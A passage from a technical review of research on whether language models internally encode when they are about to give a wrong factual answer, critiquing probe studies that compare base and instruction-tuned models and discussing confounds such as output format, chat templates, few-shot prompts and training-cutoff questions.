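Sharpening doesn't seem to create commitment failures. They become more common with size in the Llama base models too, rising from 18% to 40% of errors, and in Qwen2.5-72B they make up 42% of errors in the base version and 41% in the instruct version. Tuning instead changes how confident the wrong choice looks. Right answers sharpen too, so this need not make errors harder to detect, but the fall in average AUROC from 0.774 to 0.735 suggests that they become slightly harder to detect.

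Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured sharpening at each stage of Tülu 3, a publicly documented series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted answers with a confidence of at least 95%, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The last column of this table is calculated from their counts:

| Stage | Entropy of first token | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
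|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| After SFT | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| After DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and it falls at every stage. Confident errors become almost 14 times as common, the figure the paper emphasises, but confident right answers also become almost four times as common. Among answers with confidence above 95%, the error rate rises from 4% to 13%.

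These numbers may be unreliable, because other parts of the paper contradict each other. One table lists the base version of Mistral-7B at 52.3% accuracy on two datasets combined, while another lists it at 28.5% on one and 45.1% on the other. The paper also reports that, with identical prompts, instruct models without their chat template make 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models. But according to its appendix, the base models got an instruction and two solved examples, while the instruct models got only the question.

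Huang and colleagues also looked for early signs of error in Mistral-7B using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. For answers with final confidence above 95%, the results in the middle layers were much the same whether the answer was right or wrong, and the model settled on its final token only in roughly the last 15% of layers. They conclude that confident errors give no early warning. But the logit lens detects only information that is already in the form the output layer uses. A trained probe can detect other information, and the middle-layer probe on the 9B instruct Qwen model predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.85 before the answer began. That test covered all the model's answers, not just the confident ones, so probes may also miss the most confident errors.

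### Several kinds of uncertainty

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained linear probes to predict the errors of six base models on 16 datasets, ranging from trivia to arithmetic and programming. They labelled each question by whether the model's most probable next token matched the answer, and trained a probe at every layer for each dataset. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer's probe was right 69% of the time on average.

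These probes found nearly orthogonal directions. A probe trained on one dataset usually performed at about chance on the others, though a probe trained on one set of maths problems often worked on another. Cohen and colleagues infer that a base model learns several kinds of uncertainty. Each probe may instead have learned which questions in its own dataset were hard, which would also give a different direction for each dataset.

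The paper compares its accuracies with a baseline of 50%, which is appropriate only if right and wrong answers are equally common. The best score for Llama-3.2-1B is 85.7%, on PopQA, where such a small model probably gets most questions wrong. If the researchers didn't balance the two classes, always predicting an error might do just as well. The same model's GSM8K probe scored only 44.4% even at its best layer, so some of the scores must be very noisy.

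Cohen and colleagues also claim that tuning significantly improves the signal. They tested two instruct models and a version of Mistral-7B trained to use an extra "I don't know" token. That version had further training on ordinary text, with a loss that lets the model put probability on the new token when it is uncertain. Averaging the paper's best-layer accuracies over the 16 datasets gives mixed results:

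| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction tuning | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Mistral-7B, "I don't know" token | 68.9% | 67.3% |

About 70% of Llama's gain comes from three sets of maths problems. On the five factual datasets, Llama's average rises only from 71.8% to 72.5%, and Qwen's stays at 74%. So there is hardly any sign that instruction tuning made factual errors easier to predict.

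The paper bases its claim on a different comparison, which averages accuracy across all datasets at the same layer. The tuned models do better in this comparison, and their accuracy peaks several layers earlier. Both results could be right if tuning brings the signals for different datasets into the same layers without making the best signals stronger.

### High scores on supplied answers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) report much higher scores in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. Their best-layer probes reached an AUROC of 0.951 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.959 in the instruct version. With the same probe settings, the averages over Llama, Mistral and Qwen were 0.952 for base models and 0.957 for instruct models.

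However, the datasets supplied both the right and wrong responses, so the models didn't write the answers. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the response. The scores therefore measure how well a probe can judge a supplied answer, as in Du and colleagues' work on truth directions. The "mean shift" of the title is also calculated the same way as their truth direction. This direction alone had an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

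Plausibility, in the sense of the probability the model assigns to the text, can't explain these scores. Perplexity, which is low when that probability is high, had an AUROC of only 0.533. Response length did little better, between 0.51 and 0.61. The probes could still have used other differences in how people or models wrote the right and wrong responses. The directions for the three datasets were nearly orthogonal, which fits both this explanation and the one Lee and colleagues prefer, that different types of hallucination have different directions.

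The paper also reports a small pilot on answers that a model wrote itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA and got 370 wrong. The direction computed from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, slightly below chance, although a probe on supplied answers had reached 0.943 for the same model and benchmark. The paper doesn't report how well a probe trained on the model's own answers performs, so the model may still encode a signal of its own errors. But the pilot shows that a score of 0.95 on supplied answers is very weak evidence that a method can detect errors in answers a model writes itself.

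The base version of Llama-3.1-8B appears both here and among the Llama base models that Yeom and colleagues found at 0.50 to 0.63. The two results are compatible because the tasks are so different:

| | Yeom and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the answer | The model | The dataset |
| When the probe reads the state | Before the answer | After the answer |
| Layer | Last | Best |
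| Labelled examples | 1,000 | 4,135 to 20,000 per dataset |
| AUROC for base Llama models | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.951 |

The first two rows probably account for most of the difference, since the model only has to recognise a supplied answer. The quality of the probe also matters. A hidden state in these models has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on 1,000 examples can easily overfit. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruct models, penalising large weights more heavily (stronger regularisation) raised the AUROC of a last-layer probe from 0.889 to 0.921. That improvement is larger than the average last-layer gap between the base and instruct versions of Qwen.

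### Following the signal through training

Comparing a base model with its finished instruct version can't show when a signal appeared. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the signal in Pythia, a family of base models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At different checkpoints, they gave each model the start of a statement, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and trained a probe on the last token to predict whether the model could recall the fact.

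Their labels are for single facts instead of whole entities, which matters because a model may recognize Michael Jordan without knowing the hospital where he was born. Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others for about half of the 3,669 entities, so a probe couldn't classify all the facts about these entities correctly from the name alone. The test AUROC was 0.90 for Gemma 2 2B and between 0.84 and 0.86 for Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. It was only 0.55 for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters.

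The probe did no better than its baseline on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with random weights. Its accuracy rose early in pretraining and soon levelled off, but the rise was small. On the fully trained model, the probe was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the baseline.

The labels are also a loose measure of confabulation. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if most of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable ones, and as forgotten if they were in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. They left out the cases in between. A model can easily have the right release year among 500 candidates and still write a wrong one. The probe could therefore be partly learning which kinds of fact have few possible answers.

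In another test, they put example statements before the prompt, and the accuracy of a probe trained without examples fell from 82% to between 65% and 75%. Anyone who runs the few-shot control for base and instruct models should therefore train new probes on the few-shot prompts.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measures a related signal across checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which had to choose among six candidates using information in the prompt. Over pretraining, the model made fewer errors overall, but the number of wrong answers for which a probe could still find the right candidate grew from 75 to 225. Pretraining can evidently add information to the hidden state faster than the model learns to use it in its answers.

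*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers both pretraining and post-training in Olmo 3, using probes that appear to detect whether supplied text is true. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with a million labels, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 at the end of the second. Post-training reduced it further. The second stage is Olmo 3's midtraining, which includes instruction data, so some of the signal in the released base model may come from that data.

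None of these studies follows a probe for the model's own errors from a base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could run this experiment, using the same few-shot prompt at every stage and probing just before the commitment step. For Olmo 3, they should also include a checkpoint from before midtraining.

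## How a base model's output format can fake or hide self-knowledge

Researchers train a probe to predict a model's own errors using labels that mark each answer as right or wrong. Nearly every output of an instruction-tuned model is an answer or a refusal, so a "wrong" label usually does mean the model answered incorrectly. A base model continues a document, and the continuation may be another question, a list or a blank line. If the grader marks these as wrong answers, a probe can score well just by predicting the form of the output. These formats can also hide a real signal, because the probe may read the hidden state before the model has retrieved an answer.

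### Continuations that are not attempts to answer

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that studies of reasoning in base models wrongly treat every output as an attempt at a correct answer. Pretraining rewards likely text, and even good textbooks contain wrong answers. The three researchers found a passage in OLMo 2's pretraining data that demonstrates a common mistake in using supply and demand. A base model given a multiple-choice question might therefore write "C" and then explain why C is wrong, or make "C" part of a new exercise that asks whether the answer above is true or false. A grader that reads only the letter records C as the model's answer in both cases. Such an error isn't a confabulation, since the model may well encode the right answer.

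Chan and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, and their evidence for the true-or-false continuation is anecdotal. Their experiment tested logic. They gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 versions in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." Most of the models usually completed both kinds with the clause that hadn't yet been repeated, which is a valid conclusion for the first kind and a fallacy for the second. They take this as evidence that the models follow a verbal pattern without regard to validity. But they tested no instruction-tuned models, and people commit the same fallacy, so the result doesn't show whether the models failed to attempt the task or reasoned poorly.

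Non-attempts are probably much rarer when the prompt contains several solved questions. Nakkiran and colleagues measured good calibration with five examples in the prompt, which would be hard to explain if many outputs weren't answers. Without examples, non-attempts could be common enough to determine a probe's score.

Suppose a base model produces 1,000 outputs. In 400 of them it writes something other than an answer, and the grader marks all of these wrong. The other 600 are attempts, 300 right and 300 wrong, which makes 700 errors in total. Now take a probe that gives every non-attempt the same high risk score and every attempt the same low one. A randomly chosen error outranks a right answer if it is a non-attempt and ties with it otherwise, so

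$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{400}{700} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{300}{700} \approx 0.79$$

On the 600 attempts alone, all the scores are equal and the AUROC is 0.50, so the probe can't predict which facts the model lacks. The probe is also easy to train, because the last hidden state of the prompt determines the next token, and a new question usually begins with different tokens from an answer. If the instruct version attempts every question and its probe has an AUROC of 0.70, the base model will seem to have the stronger signal, even though only the instruct model's probe predicts factual errors.

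Non-attempts can also lower a score. Suppose another probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on the attempts, and its scores have the same distribution on non-attempts as on attempts. A non-attempt then outranks a right answer with probability 0.65, halfway between 0.80 and 0.50. Over all 1,000 outputs, the AUROC is (300 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.65)/700, or about 0.71.

The obvious control is to score only attempted answers, and to decide which outputs count as attempts without knowing whether they are correct. This could remove a real signal if the model drifts into other text mainly when it doesn't know the answer. Researchers can check for this by sampling each question many times. If questions with more non-attempts also have a higher error rate among their attempts, the non-attempts are informative about what the model knows.

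### Scoring text that runs on

Base models often don't stop after an answer. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may write "Paris" and then invent a question about Spain. A grader that requires an exact match marks this wrong. A grader that accepts the right answer anywhere in the text, as Yeom and colleagues' does for short answers, can mark a wrong response correct. For example, it would accept a list of all the nominees for an Academy Award because the list includes the winner. In both cases the label depends partly on the length and form of the output, which a probe may be able to predict.

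A scoring rule that looks harmless on an instruct model can be a serious problem for a base model. *Who Put the I in AI?* provides an example from a study of what language models write about their own minds. The study sorted outputs into denials, assertions, hedges and deflections by searching for words and phrases. For most of the models, the original script searched only the first sentence. Searching the full stored text changed about 20% of the labels for the OLMo 2 base model, but only about 8% for its tuned versions.

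The patterns also mislabelled some outputs of the finished assistant. One prompt quoted a sentence such as "I am conscious" and asked what had generated it. The patterns counted 72 replies as assertions, but all 72 only repeated the quoted sentence and discussed where it came from. The patterns also treat "I don't" as a denial, so they would count "I don't know" as a denial of consciousness. Adding such phrases to the list of hedges changed only one label for the finished assistant. But in a study of whether base models admit ignorance, a rule that counts "I don't know" as a denial could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

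Cutting off the run-on text helps, but the cut has to suit the model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why instruction-tuned models give in to a user's wrong opinion, graded only the first line of each free-form trivia answer. For the two Qwen3.5 base models that almost always began with a blank line, that first line would be empty, and nearly every answer would count as wrong unless the program first removed leading blank lines.

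Chen and colleagues also needed plausible wrong answers, which they took from the model's own next-best continuations. Some of these echoed the question or ran on, so they used a second language model to check that each one was a sensible short answer. A similar check could separate a base model's attempts to answer from its other outputs, as long as the checking model isn't given the correct answer.

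### Reading the state before the answer begins

Filler confuses the grader, and the results for the Qwen base models suggest it can also delay a signal until after the end of the prompt. The probe reads at the end of the prompt, so it would miss a delayed signal. A simple model shows how much of a signal this delay could hide.

Suppose the base and instruct versions have exactly the same signal at the moment they begin to answer. It is on before 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. The instruct version always answers immediately. The base version writes filler first on a share *f* of the questions, equally often for right and wrong answers, and computes the signal only after the filler. At the end of the prompt, the signal is then on before 0.8(1 − *f*) of the wrong answers and 0.2(1 − *f*) of the right ones, so a probe there has

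$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + 0.3\,(1 - f)$$

If the base model writes filler half the time, the probe scores 0.65. If it writes filler 95% of the time, the probe scores 0.515, which is close to chance. Someone comparing the two models would then think instruction tuning created the signal, even though both models have the same signal.

Ending the prompt just before the answer can prevent the model from writing filler first. In their comparison of base and instruct models, Chen and colleagues ended every prompt with "The answer is (", which makes the option letter the natural next token. However, this leaves the model no natural way to hedge, so the format is suited to testing whether a signal exists but not whether the model would act on it. Letting the model write its filler and probing afterwards avoids this restriction.

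A probe on the right token can still miss the model's answer if it reads too early a layer. Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of multiple-choice prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four letters had roughly equal probabilities up to layer 16 of 32, and the correct letter's probability rose sharply only after that. Copying hidden states between prompts confirmed that the choice of letter enters the last token's state at about this depth. A probe on an earlier layer could still detect how hard the question is, but it can't detect which letter the model has chosen.

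### Option letters

To answer with a letter, a model has to match the option it favours to the letter beside it. A base model that does this unreliably may fall back on a favourite letter, and its errors are then weak evidence of what it knows. It is unclear how often recent base models fail in this way, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that six base models were well calibrated when answering MMLU questions by letter, which suggests that these models usually match options to letters correctly.

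A probe that predicts a model's own errors can look excellent even when most of those errors come from the output format. Suppose a model internally selects the right option on 80% of questions and a random wrong option on the rest, but always writes "A". If right options are spread evenly over the four letters, its written answer is right 25% of the time. A probe that reads the selected option, and predicts an error whenever it isn't A, flags 93% of the errors and 20% of the right answers, for an AUROC of 0.87. Yet in 80% of the errors, the model had selected the right option and written the wrong letter.

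Chen and colleagues used two tests that would detect such a model. In the first, they swapped the letter of the correct option with that of each wrong option in turn, leaving the texts in place. In the second, they swapped the texts and left the letters in place. They kept a question only if the model still preferred the correct text after each of the six swaps, so their tests apply only to questions the model gets right. A study of errors could instead keep questions on which the model chooses the same text after every swap, whether or not that text is correct.

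They also looked for the attention heads that retrieve the answer. They ran each question once with its normal letters and once with two letters swapped, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved back to the original letter. Nine of the ten strongest heads were the same in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the average effect of the top ten was nearly identical (0.118 and 0.117). The base model apparently links options to letters by the same mechanism as the instruct model. But the comparison covers only questions that were usable for both versions, so it doesn't show how often the base model fails the swap tests.

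Yeom and colleagues reported that probes for a model's own errors performed weakly on Llama base models. If the base model retrieves answers through the same heads once it is prompted for a letter, a difference in format could plausibly explain part of the gap between its probe results and the instruct model's. Shared heads wouldn't prove this, because a model can retrieve an answer without encoding whether that answer is wrong.

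### Chat templates

Base and instruct models usually get different prompts because many base models can't handle a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. This is probably because a template marks turns with special tokens that rarely or never appear in pretraining text, so the base model has had little chance to learn what follows them. A probe for the model's own errors would be useless on such output, since there would be almost no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

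Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the base and instruct models open questions such as "what fascinates you?" They gave the base model each question as plain text with an instruction to answer it, and used the instruct model's usual chat format. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's outputs and 34% of the instruct model's. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from that of the format. They note that a few-shot prompt in a matching format would be a cleaner test, but they didn't run it.

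Chen's study of sycophancy comes closer to a matched comparison. Chen and colleagues gave both models the bare statement "The answer is (B)." This avoids the phrase "I believe the answer is (B)", which relies on a convention about who "I" is that a base model may not follow. The heads that carry this opinion to the end of the prompt already existed in the base model, and seven of the ten strongest were the same in both models. But the instruct model's ten strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051). Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to post-training, but the instruct model kept its chat template, which could account for some of it. Running the instruct model on the plain prompt as well would show whether it does.

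*Who Put the I in AI?* includes that extra run. It covers the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at four stages: base, after SFT, after DPO, and the finished Instruct model. At each stage, the model produced 25 continuations for each of ten statements about itself in five different wordings, 1,250 in all. The study ran the three tuned versions both with their chat template and on the same raw text as the base model. The table shows how often they described themselves as an AI in the first person, and how often they denied a statement after the prompt had told them that they had no inner life:

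| Stage | AI self-description, raw text | AI self-description, chat template | Denial, raw text | Denial, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.8% | – | 53.6% | – |
| After SFT | 7.1% | 31.1% | 52.8% | 96.0% |
| After DPO | 5.5% | 33.5% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| Instruct | 5.2% | 33.8% | 48.8% | 92.0% |

With the template, the Instruct model describes itself as an AI 32 percentage points more often than the base model. On raw text, the difference is only about 3 points. A comparison that gave the base model raw text and the tuned model its template would show a large effect of training without revealing that it depends on the template. (The base model's high rate of denial partly reflects how common words like "no" are in ordinary text.)

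By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that most of the increase in calibration error after tuning also appears on a plain prompt, and the chat template adds only a little. So some effects of tuning appear on any text, while others, probably including abstention, need the chat format. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport in a conversation but guessed one in plain text. Testing a tuned model only on plain text could therefore make it look as if it had never learned to abstain, so experiments need both formats.

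Another control holds the text fixed and compares the probabilities that each version of the model assigns to it. Given the raw text "As an AI language model, I don't have", the OLMo 2 base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013, and the SFT version gave it 0.246. Fine-tuning had changed how the model handles such sentences even without a template, although its free continuations of raw text changed only a little. For confabulation, researchers could show every checkpoint the same written answers, but this would test how well a model judges supplied text, as with the truth directions, and not whether it encodes an error it is about to make.

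### Few-shot examples and hedging

Few-shot examples solve several of these problems by showing the base model what form an answer should take. Chan and colleagues warn that the examples can also introduce a confound, because a model may copy their superficial features, such as how often each kind of answer occurs. If questions go unanswered in some examples, the model may decline to answer at a similar rate regardless of what it knows.

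*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026), a competition entry from October 2026, shows how well the method can work. It describes a system that extracts facts from a language model with at most 32 billion parameters, without looking anything up or fine-tuning the model. The facts include the areas of places, venue capacities and the cities where people died. Almost 20% of the test cases have no valid answer, for instance because the person is still alive.

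They made the base model's output scorable mainly by giving it a sentence to complete instead of a question. The prompt contains a few complete lines, such as one giving the area of Lake Victoria, and ends with an unfinished one, "The total area of Vygozero is". The only natural continuation is a number. They cut each output at the first line break to remove any run-on text, and for numerical facts they ignored outputs without a readable number. They sampled 64 to 256 outputs per case and kept the answers that recurred often enough. For areas, they also chose examples across the full range of sizes to avoid biasing the answers towards one magnitude.

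Khalil and Mourad compared four pairs of base and tuned models on the areas of 100 places, counting an answer as correct if it was within 5%. The first three columns of numbers show how often the most common answer was correct. The last shows how much the score of the complete system on the official test fell when they replaced the base model with the tuned one and left the prompts unchanged:

| Model | Base, sentence completion | Tuned, sentence completion | Tuned, chat | Fall in full-system score |
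|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 37% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 59% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 0.000 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.016 |

The tuned Gemma 3 models do much worse even with the base model's prompt, so the changed weights must be responsible. In the other two pairs, the full-system gap is close to zero, which suggests the loss depends on how the developer tuned the model. The accuracies on areas are slightly too high because Khalil and Mourad chose the best wording for each model on the same 100 places they used to measure accuracy.

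The right area appeared in at least one sample for 95% of places in the base model, but only 69% in the tuned 27B model. The paper concludes that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned, which is probably too strong. There were only 8 to 12 samples per wording, and tuning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so the tuned model could retain a right answer that doesn't appear in a small sample.

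These results look very different from those of Yeom and colleagues, who found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model did far worse on short factual questions than its instruct version. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't contradict each other. But it would be unwise to assume that a base model's errors show gaps in its knowledge before trying a prompt that suits it.

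Khalil and Mourad's examples also show the model how to hedge. For facts that may have no valid answer, about a third of the examples end in "none". If the model had copied this rate at random, its "none" answers would have been correct about as often as there was no valid answer, which was roughly 20% of the time overall and at most about 42% for any single kind of fact. In the full system, 72% of the "none" answers were correct, and they covered 89% of the cases with no valid answer, so the base model was evidently doing more than copying.

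However, "none" in these examples means that no valid answer exists, not that the model lacks the answer. The system also returns an empty answer when the samples disagree too much, and it names a city of death only if at least 40% of 128 samples agree on it. An empty final output therefore doesn't show whether the model classified the person as alive or failed to recall the city. Khalil and Mourad added a separate check of whether the person was alive, because the model would otherwise sometimes consistently name a city of death for a living person, an error that measuring agreement misses.

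Researchers could vary the share of prompt examples that answer "I don't know" to test whether the model's hedging comes from the examples or from a signal in the model. This share will probably affect how often the model declines to answer. If the same questions remain the most likely to get "I don't know" at every setting, and the model gets those questions wrong more often when it does answer, then the examples only set the threshold for a signal the model already has.

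### What "base" means in recent models

Even a well-designed comparison between base and instruction-tuned models can mislead if the base model has already learned from assistant-style text. Chan and colleagues discuss the objection that developers often mix instruction data into pretraining, citing Qwen's 2023 technical report as an example. They also cite a 2025 study in which adding questions with written-out reasoning and correct answers to the pretraining data improved base models' reasoning, even after post-training. The Olmo 3 developers likewise report deliberately including instruction data in midtraining. Chan and colleagues reply that pretraining data still contains unfiltered wrong answers, so a base model's output remains an unreliable sign that it is trying to answer correctly. That is a fair defence of their argument about reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether a signal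 of self-knowledge arose from ordinary text.

Chatbot text also gets into pretraining data from the web. *Who Put the I in AI?* found no instances of "as an AI language model" in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which was collected before transcripts of AI assistants were widely available. In Dolma v1.7, a newer collection that approximates OLMo 2's training data, the phrase occurs about 730 times, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. In OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data, it occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens.

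This small amount of text seems to have been enough for the base model to imitate a chatbot, but not by default. Across checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining, 765 of 40,000 continuations contained a first-person statement by an AI, and 74% of these came from prompts that told a story about a chatbot. Pythia-410M, trained on the Pile, had only 62 matches in 42,500 continuations, all of them accidental. If a recent base model writes "I don't know" after a prompt formatted as a conversation, it may therefore be imitating an assistant from its training data.

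This makes older models a useful check. The larger Pythia models were also trained on the Pile, and Tamoyan and colleagues could predict fairly well whether these models would recall a fact, although their probe on the 1.4-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate than its baseline. The signal they found is unlikely to come from chatbot transcripts.

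## Whether a probe reads the model's state or only the question

Even if a base model answers every question directly and the grader makes no mistakes, a probe may learn only which questions look hard. Hard questions tend to contain rarer names, more recent dates and more specialised words, all of which are visible in the question's text.

Researchers can't fully separate what a probe learns from the model's state from what it learns from the question, because the model computes its hidden state at the end of the prompt from the question alone. With fixed weights, the same question always produces the same state, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle predict whatever the probe predicts. Researchers can still test whether errors are much easier to predict from the state than from simple features of the text. If they are, the advantage comes from something the model learned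 in training. The state may reflect whether the model learned the particular fact, or just a better sense of which questions are hard.

### Questions from after the training cutoff

Asking about events after a model's training data ends is an easy way to find questions it can't answer. Kazei points out that if the other questions are easy ones about earlier events, "answered correctly" and "before the cutoff" become almost the same label. A probe for correctness may then detect only whether a question is about a recent event.

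This confound can account for nearly all of a probe's accuracy. In Kazei's data, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered 239 of 296 questions from before the cutoff, but only 1 of 488 from after it. A rule that predicts a right answer on every earlier question and an error on every later one would be correct 92.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the best probe on the model's hidden states.

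To separate the two labels, Kazei included obscure questions from before the cutoff, whose answers the model probably saw in training. For example, when asked who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, Qwen3-1.7B answered Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt. The full set covers science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those from after the cutoff. Within the first two groups, detecting the cutoff doesn't help predict errors.

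### Comparing the probe with text classifiers

Obscure questions can still differ from well-known ones in their wording, so Kazei also trained four classifiers that had no access to the model's hidden states. One used the words and word pairs in each question, with more weight on those that appear in few questions (TF-IDF). Another used eight surface features, such as the question's length, its number of capitalised words and any year it mentioned. A third added the domain to these features, and a fourth added both the domain and the category, which indicates whether a person had expected the question to be hard.

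The margin is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of the strongest text classifier. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Strongest text classifier | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
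| Correct or not, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation, all failures | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats the strongest text classifier by only 3 points, so its 32-point lead over guessing is not strong evidence of self-knowledge. The probe's accuracy at predicting correctness varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, and all three of its correctness margins over text classifiers are within that variation.

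This doesn't show that Qwen3-1.7B has no signal of its own errors. When Kazei repeated the comparison on 30 random subsets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the margin for all questions averaged 4.3 points and was positive every time. The margins within the two narrower groups were about 1 point and could easily be zero. Some of the choices in the analysis also matter more than margins of this size:

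- The strongest classifier for the first two rows used a human judgment of difficulty that isn't in the question. Without it, the margins would be 4.5 and 3.7 points.
- To prevent overfitting, the probe compressed each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16. Varying this between 4 and 64 changed the peak accuracy by up to 5 points.
- With labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, the probe's lead over the word-based classifier rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points.

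The probe for refusals has a clearer advantage over the question text alone, with a margin of 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was only 2.2 points, because that model refused nearly every post-cutoff question it failed and the text alone predicted its refusals 93.6% of the time.

However, a probe can predict a refusal without detecting that the model lacks a fact. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and Kazei found that the probe's direction mostly corresponds to the word "as". The probe can therefore succeed just by detecting that the model is about to write a stock phrase. It would probably detect little in a base model that has never learned the phrase.

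### Larger margins in Llama 3.2 3B

Kazei also tested correctness probes on questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The margin for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Refusals explain only a small part of the Llama margins. Refusals count as failures in the probe's target, and Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions. When Kazei removed all refusals, the margins fell to 20.8 and 17.7 points, which are still large.

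Kazei suggests that the signal comes from Llama 3's post-training. That training included a factuality stage in which the developers found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, then trained it on generated refusals. A model that represents whether it knows the answer would learn to refuse these questions more easily. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe a similar stage.

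But a margin also depends on how well the text classifiers do. With refusals removed on PopQA, the probe's accuracy was 82.4% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen3-1.7B, while the strongest text classifier's was 61.6% for Llama and 75.9% for Qwen. So most of the gap between the two margins exists because Qwen's errors are easier to predict from the question, although Kazei argues that the lower baseline doesn't explain the gap. On TriviaQA, the probes differ by 5 points and the text classifiers by 3.5, so the larger part of that gap comes from the hidden states.

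The text classifiers for Llama also had fewer training examples on PopQA, with 102 of each outcome compared with 355 for Qwen. This may have hurt them more than it hurt a probe with 16 inputs. It can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B had about as few examples as Llama and still had a small margin.

Kazei tested only instruction-tuned models with at most about 4 billion parameters. A probe on a base model should have to pass the same test, but the study has no base-model result. The obvious next experiment is to run the same comparison on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. If its margin is already about 20 points, the factuality training didn't create the signal. If the margin is close to zero, and the base model is answering in the expected format, Kazei's explanation becomes much more likely. For now, Llama's pretraining could also be responsible, since the model families differ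 in that too.

### Using one dataset's probe on another

A probe that has learned only one dataset's wording should fail on another. Kazei therefore trained correctness probes on each of the three datasets and tested them on the other two without retraining. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome by 18.9 points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on the others, keeping about 81% of their lead. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the probes did slightly worse than this baseline on average when tested on the other datasets.

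The 81% is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the baseline is always guessing the more common outcome, which is far easier to beat than the text classifiers. The test also includes refusals, which Llama produces often on all three datasets. On Kazei's own questions, Llama gave 240 right answers and refused 475 of the questions from after the cutoff. A perfect detector of those refusals, with no other information, would classify 91.2% of the questions correctly. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored about 94% on Kazei's questions, so they may have transferred mostly by detecting that the model was about to refuse.

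Cohen and colleagues found that probes for base models' errors usually dropped to about chance on a new dataset. The base models had no learned habit of refusing that could have helped a probe transfer, so this drop is not clear evidence that instruction tuning makes the signal more general.

### Removing the shortcut from the training data

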